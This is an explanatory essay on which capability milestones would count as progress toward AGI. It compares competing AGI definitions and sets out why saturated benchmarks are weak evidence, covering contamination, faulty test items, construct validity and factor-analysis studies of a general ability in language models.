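# Which Capability Milestones Would Count as Real Progress Toward AGI

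## What is meant by AGI, and by progress toward it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. Both had in mind GPT-6 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI released on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

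Four days later, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This criticism applies more to Huang, who gave no definition, than to Brockman, who used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*. But OpenAI's description is too vague to settle much. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age (2026) which humans the comparison covers, what the system must be smarter at, and what tools and memory it may use. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* so his standard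 did not depend on Astra. Nvidia also supplied the chips for Astra's training and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties don't make Huang's claim false, but they are a good reason to want his standard in writing.

The term AGI was vague before it attracted commercial interest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers thought that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field to single tasks. Fortune (2025) recounts an early definition of AGI as a system that could "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". This didn't specify who counts as competent, and other researchers later required AGI to match the best human expert at every task. Mitchell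 says that robots kept failing at physical jobs like folding laundry, and AGI came to mean only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Four definitions applied to one system

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the milestones that matter are jobs done to a professional standard across most of the economy, and puzzle scores matter little. The evidence for Astra is mixed. OpenAI reports that it completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows. But Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Neither test comes close to covering most economically valuable work. Johnson objects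 to the definition itself. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asks why that should set the threshold for intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds the broader view that an AGI must match the full range of human cognition. The relevant milestone is then closing the last gap with human abilities, and any remaining gap is enough to refute a claim to have reached AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, used this standard when he told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expects that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The definition's main attraction is that it is hard to satisfy by choosing favourable tasks. However, there is no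 agreed list of human cognitive abilities to check a system against, and Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply such a list. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on which test results rise and fall together. There are ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for a tenth of an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI. A milestone here is a rise in an ability where machines are weak, above all the storage of new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. Astra's score is unknown. In August 2026, just before its release, the project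 page listed scores only for GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%). Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI and "not economy-level AI", since the test doesn't cover specialised professional know-how. A system could therefore reach 100% and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a milestone has to be success at an unfamiliar task, with a measure of how much experience the learner needed. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test this. It is a collection of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out both the goal and how to reach it. This is the definition under which Astra looks strongest, since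 it scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model.

The same model therefore has a record result under one definition, an uneven one under another and no result under a third. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reached a similar finding more formally. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic one without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise has no bearing on Astra. It is useful for its diagnosis that these definitions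 measure different quantities, so more test results alone cannot bring the people who hold them to agree.

### Depth and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that separates how well a system does something from how many things it can do. Much of the talk of "human-level" AI confuses the two. The scheme has six levels of performance (No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman) and classifies systems as either narrow or general. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate, as Musser (2026) puts it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

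The scheme explains why some people think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it came with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He judges them mainly by breadth and requires little depth. Morris and her colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as "Emerging" AGI, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. They said no system had yet reached "Competent" AGI, the level that Aguilera Briones says fits most earlier conceptions of the term.

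The scheme helps in judging milestones by distinguishing gains in depth from gains in breadth. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, is a gain in depth in one subject. To show a gain in breadth, Astra would need to do competent work in many more subjects. However, the scheme is not specific enough to place Astra on the grid. According to Scientific American, Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to set the level of human skill for comparison.

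The same level name can mean different things in different frameworks. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra met the criteria for "competent AGI" it had published in August 2025. Forrester at least set its criteria a year ahead, but they require a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is closer to narrow than to general on DeepMind's generality dimension.

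### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's definition rests on the difference between skill and the ability to acquire skills, which most test scores don't show. A skill is competence at some task, however the system came by it, while the ability to acquire skills lets a learner become competent at a task it has not met before. Suppose two pianists play the same piece equally well, but one has practised it for ten years and the other learned it this week. A recording would not show which of them could learn a new piece by Friday. To judge that, a listener would need to know how much each had practised.

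If a company trains a model on enough examples of one kind of problem, the model may get better at those problems without getting better at other kinds. This is why Chollet rejects performance as the unit of measurement. ARC Prize applies the same contrast to tests in its account of a preview of ARC-AGI-3, saying that static tests check whether the test-taker can recall the right answer, while interactive tests check whether it can explore, learn, plan and adapt in a new environment.

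A fair reply is that someone who hires a lawyer or uses a translation program cares about the work, not how the competence arose. Morris and her colleagues took roughly this position when they chose to grade what a system demonstrably does and leave its inner workings as a separate scientific question. The reply is persuasive for a known list of tasks, but weaker for AGI, because "general" includes tasks that nobody has listed yet, and a system could handle those only if it can acquire new skills.

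People also disagree about when the learning must happen. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), the interviewer observes that a language model has already done its learning and asks whether AGI requires one that keeps learning. Brockman regards the mechanism as a detail, provided the system adapts to its user as one would expect. The memory could sit in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad of notes. Forrester grants that Astra taught itself to play the ARC-AGI-3 games but adds that "the learning dies with the run". A person would still know something about a game hours after learning it.

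### The vocabulary of testing

A **benchmark**, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. **Saturation** is the point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on the day of Astra's release.

Whether he was right depends on the **harness**, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Astra's lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, features OpenAI designed for it. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival,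 while the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's full product would get.

A **human baseline** is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks, and the description matters as much as the number. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, so the figure excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that each environment had people who solved it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes records of environments that only two or three testers finished.

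A **held-out test** uses tasks that the testers keep from developers and out of training data, so that a system cannot have practised on them. Astra's two scores come from ARC Prize's Semi-Private set, which is not fully private because anyone who tests a model over the internet has to send the tasks to the company that runs it.

### Arrival and progress

ARC Prize concluded from Astra's results that the model represents "meaningful progress towards generalization", but the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". These positions are consistent because showing progress toward AGI requires different evidence from showing that a system has reached it.

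To claim that AGI has arrived is to claim that a system meets every part of the definition. Failure on a task that any AGI should manage is therefore strong evidence against the claim, while success removes only one objection. ARC Prize, for example, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but it said at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not be proof of AGI. On this reading, the figure that matters for a claim of arrival is Astra's 62.7%, which shows that Astra has not yet fully met this condition.

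Evidence that AGI has arrived must also come from a single system. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society accepts this as relevant to what OpenAI is developing, but warns against crediting Astra with abilities that a different system displayed. This objection does not apply to claims about progress in the field as a whole.

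A claim of progress requires comparing an earlier system with a later one on the same tasks under the same conditions, so changing the harness between the two can invalidate it. It also requires an argument that the tasks test an ability the definition requires. A system can improve a lot by this measure without getting closer to AGI in the respect that matters most. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. That is 33 points more than GPT-5, but the model would still be unable to retain anything new, which a well-educated adult can do.

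Some of the people closest to claims about AGI no longer focus on a single moment of arrival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". If they are right, a single date matters less than a series of milestones, which are stated achievements that are each meant to show a step toward AGI. We then have to judge each milestone by what its test leaves out. By ARC Prize's own account, ARC-AGI-3 leaves out a good deal, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks.

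## Why is a saturated benchmark weak evidence of general intelligence?

A high score is evidence that a system is general only so far as a system without general ability would be unlikely to get it. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new system is general, and that a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. How much a pass should change our minds depends on how often narrow systems pass, meaning systems whose skill doesn't reach far beyond the tasks their developers prepared them for. If narrow systems pass 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system which passed is general:

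(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

If narrow systems pass only 3% of the time, the last product shrinks from 0.48 to 0.024 and the answer rises from 27% to about 88%. These numbers are invented, and real systems don't divide cleanly into general and narrow. But the general system passes equally often in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often the narrow ones pass.

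The easier test is still useful for rejecting a claim of AGI, since a failure would lower the chance from 20% to about 6%.

The narrow pass rate also tends to rise over time. When a benchmark is new, few developers have seen anything like it. By the time it saturates, its questions have usually been on the web for months or years, and companies have had strong incentives to train for it. The same test can therefore start close to the 3% case and end close to the 60% case.

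Chess shows how badly people can misjudge which abilities a task requires. Before there were chess programs, every strong player was a person with all the other abilities people have, so people naturally expected that a machine would need those abilities too. But a program can play chess using minimax search, which looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Any exam designed for humans invites the same mistake of assuming that a machine needs general intelligence to do well because the people who do well have it.

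In the 1960s, chess also drew researchers toward deep tree search and minimax, which improved play, and away from other problems and methods (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*). A popular test thus encourages researchers to look for narrow methods that pass it.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. A system that has memorised the answers will pass whatever its other abilities are. *CoEval* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with a language model of only half a billion parameters that had memorised 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini, a far larger OpenAI model, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%. With so few questions, the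 seven-point gap between the models could be due to chance, but the small model's 26-point fall is too large to explain that way.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect in real models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). By then, the top models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and checked that it was no harder. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

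Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set. Scores tended to drop further for models more likely to generate GSM8k questions word for word, which suggests that those models had partly memorised them. But the leading models of the time scored almost as well as before. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. So contamination had inflated the scores of some models that could also do the maths.

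Those models are now old, and more recent evidence is worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have finished their initial training on text but have not yet been tuned into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of them was in its input. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8k, counting only items where both the full question and the reference answer matched.

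When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so ERNIE's real level probably lies between its two averages.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so the evidence that it contains benchmark questions is indirect. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. He estimated that contamination raised the scores of the six models he studied, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, by three to five points. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation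 of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to supply a hidden answer option. They succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions. However, some of the new questions had patterns that gave the missing option away, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model had seen the question before.

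Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, offer some reassurance. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on original test questions and again by their scores on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination reorders a ranking only if some models benefit much more than others. In their simulation, the order changed appreciably once that advantage reached about 16 percentage points. But most of the models they tested were older, such as Llama-2 and Qwen1.5. ERNIE also looks like the kind of exception that Xiao and Cheng say is rare.

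If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays correct, so the benchmark can still help someone choose between two models. But claims about AGI usually depend on the level of a score, and a model that appears to have passed the human baseline may not have done so.

### Practice aimed at the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on the test items, by generating similar problems to train on or tuning the model to the expected form of answer. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing". One way to detect it is to alter familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the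 Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues worked to rule out that possibility for GSM1k. The models still solved most of the altered tasks, so they have real programming skill, though less than the original scores implied.

Kimi-K3.1-Pro also showed signs of having information about a test that it could not have worked out. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks for AI, requires a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. During ordinary attempts, it mentioned hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. These counts are rough because an automatic judge made them from one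 attempt per task.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied practice effects by searching the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set of competitive programming tasks. Developers filter their data for test items, but the filters look mainly for matching text, and the best single method caught 6.5% of the duplicates.

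Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related set of mystery puzzles, did not change. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but did not pose the same problems had almost no effect. The team estimated that duplicates occur naturally at a rate of about 4 items in 10,000, and training at that rate still raised scores on the unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points. The model had learned something that helped it with new items in the same format but, as far as the team could tell, did not help it with other tasks.

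The comparison with TrueDetective is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on that test when guessing would give about 24%. When a model scores this close to chance, a modest improvement in the underlying skill may not show up in its score. The experiments also used small models. Even so, the result undermines a common defence of benchmark scores, that the test items were secret. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from benefiting from training on thousands of problems of the same type.

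Once a question has been published, its difficulty does little to keep it out of training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear there, so most of the useful information in an old benchmark lies in its difficult, less exposed items. Spiesberger and colleagues did find that easier programming problems were more likely to have duplicates. But ERNIE reproduced 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and none of PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense.

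### Shortcuts and faulty items

A model can answer some benchmark questions correctly without having the ability they are supposed to test. The AIME, an American mathematics competition and popular AI benchmark, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that success on such problems doesn't predict success with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

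Faulty items are a separate problem, and the clearest evidence about them comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix passes hidden tests that the projects' own programmers wrote for the original fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate problem.

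In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name will fail. Other tests check for features that the problem description didn't request.

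Faults like these hold scores down. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, so a very good programmer who had never seen the projects would score at most about 84% without lucky guesses. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and progress may have seemed to slow partly because scores were nearing this ceiling.

The same faults make some successes suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A system that has seen the answer to such a task is more likely to pass than a skilled system that hasn't, so a pass is evidence of exposure. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from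 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at length about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, but here it was criticising one it had built and promoting a replacement it didn't control.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. AI agents working with a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had identified 249. As before, some tests rejected correct fixes. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers judged to be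 the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, could have earned at most 70 points from sound tasks. At least 10.3 points must have come from broken ones, through lax tests, good guesses about unstated requirements, or prior knowledge. Because some faults raised the score and others lowered it, we can't tell whether 80.3% overstates or understates the model's skill.

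FrontierMath had a similar history. Expert reviewers for Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, checked each problem for correctness and for shortcuts that would let a solver avoid the mathematics. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems; Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI's posts as quoted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty problems had mostly caused scores to understate the models' ability.

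As a benchmark nears saturation, broken items make up a growing share of those the best systems still fail, because systems learn to solve the sound ones. That is probably why OpenAI found so many faults among the problems that o3 kept failing. The remaining items would be the most informative if they were all sound, since the best systems pass the others, so someone who wants to know what those systems can't yet do has to check the remaining items by hand first.

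### Whether the test measures the right thing

A benchmark could be free of leaks and errors and still measure something other than the ability it is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. AI researchers borrowed this concern from psychology, where traits such as intelligence and personality cannot be measured directly, as height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic checks to AI. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of something else.

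Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers attend to this. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, by keyword and then with a language model. A team of 29 experts reviewed the rest and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they claimed to test, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term had several competing meanings or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. When comparing models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

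The review involved a good deal of judgement. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its coverage ends before the tests cited in the claims about Astra. Its most useful passage for assessing those claims may be its worked example, GSM8k. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8k a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they question treating a score on it as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general, because that inference requires a separate argument.

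Raji and colleagues think no such argument can succeed for broad abilities. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything. The museum has an arbitrary assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their main examples are ImageNet, a vast set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file format. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

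People nevertheless treated success on these tests as progress toward general intelligence. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE had eight English-language tasks, half of them question answering. The result showed that DeBERTa could do those tasks well, but gave no evidence about whether it could do anything else.

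The museum argument is weaker than it seems, because every test is finite and a finite sample can still represent a whole population. Pollsters can learn about a country from a thousand people because they know which population they are sampling and draw from it more or less at random. Benchmark designers could do the same, but few do. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easily available. Better sampling would answer most of the objection for a bounded skill like school arithmetic, but not for general intelligence, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Raji and colleagues left AGI aside and made their argument about single broad skills such as vision and language, but it applies more strongly to claims about general intelligence.

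### A saturated test that still showed a large gain

Saturation can still reflect real progress. When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

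The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the gain is not exactly 93 points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A score of 5% on the original 50 means two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have had at most 15 out of 43, or 35%. Most of the rise from 35% to 97.6% must have some other cause. The most likely one is that models got better at mathematics, although testing conditions may also have changed.

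The main ways a narrow system could cheat are also less plausible here. The problems are original, and Epoch has published only two of the 43. OpenAI's role is a concern, because it funded FrontierMath and made the model that saturated the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of those. But a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Astra missed at most one of any Tier 4 problems OpenAI had not seen, and access to the others cannot explain that result.

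Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 is therefore strong evidence of mathematical skill, because a system that was bad at mathematics would almost never score that high. But it is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a system that was excellent at mathematics and poor at most other things might well get the same score, just as Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without being generally intelligent. To count the result as evidence of generality, we would need some reason to think that such a specialist could not exist or could not score that high.

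Saturation shows that a machine can do the benchmark's tasks under test conditions, whatever method it uses. This refutes the claim that no AI system could solve research-level problems of this kind. But FrontierMath gives credit only for a correct final answer, so a sceptic can accept Astra's score and still doubt that Astra can write a sound proof or choose a problem worth solving.

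## Do gains across many tests reveal one general ability?

Few language models seem to be narrow specialists. Those that do well on mathematics tests also tend to do well on tests of history, programming and reading. If this pattern is reliable, a high mathematics score is evidence of ability in those other subjects too, which weakens the sceptic's objection that a system as narrow as Deep Blue could have earned a record score.

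Psychologists have relied on the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained this. Several researchers have since applied his approach to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

### How factor analysis works

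Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose we gave four tests to a few hundred models and got these (invented) correlations:

| | Algebra | Physics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
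| Algebra | 1 | | | |
| Physics | 0.72 | 1 | | |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | |
| Reading | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A single hidden factor can reproduce every correlation in the table. Each test has a loading, which is the correlation between its scores and the factor. With only one factor, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for physics, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for reading, the correlation between algebra and physics is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the products for the other five pairs also match the table.

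The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that the factor explains. Here the average share is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 4 = 57.5%. If algebra correlated with physics, and coding with reading, but the other pairs had correlations near zero, we would need two factors to reproduce the table.

The calculation shows that one hidden factor would be enough, but not what that factor is. If the four columns were schoolchildren's exam results, the factor might be intelligence or how good their schools were.

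### What researchers found in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the pattern better than one. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51, but between reasoning and language modelling it was only 0.22, and the true value could have been zero.

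This is weak evidence for any particular number of abilities. The sample had only 29 models, 17 of them from two companies (OpenAI and Cohere), and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. But a second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from the public site Hugging Face, removed near-copies, and reported results for 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually between 0.45 and 0.50, and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance. By this measure, language models perform more consistently across tests than people do. If scores followed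 a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that a model in the top 2% on one test should land, on average, around the top 7% on another.

However, the 12 tests were more alike than the ones psychologists give to people. They were all in text, none tested spatial ability, and nine consisted of questions from a single exam, MMLU. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor. Some tests were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. But the six tests with the fewest questions still had an average correlation of 0.63, higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, so the similarity of the tests probably isn't the whole explanation.

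Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) extends the record to December 2025, with 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Companies rarely report every benchmark, and 58% of the scores in the paper's table are missing, so Krakauer's main analysis uses five benchmarks and the 19 models with scores on all of them. He used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This sum accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores.

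The passage of time explains part of this result. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which alone would create correlations between unrelated skills, just as children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date, and repeated the analysis on those differences. The first component still captured 77% of the variance, meaning that a model that beat its expected score on one test usually did so on the others.

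The "fall" in his title is a weakening of the common factor as companies began to build different kinds of model. His evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence that a common factor exists. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. With so few models, that drop might depend on which ones happened to have complete scores. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% after September 2024, but that group had only four models, too few to test statistically. A second factor also failed his significance test in every group large enough to test.

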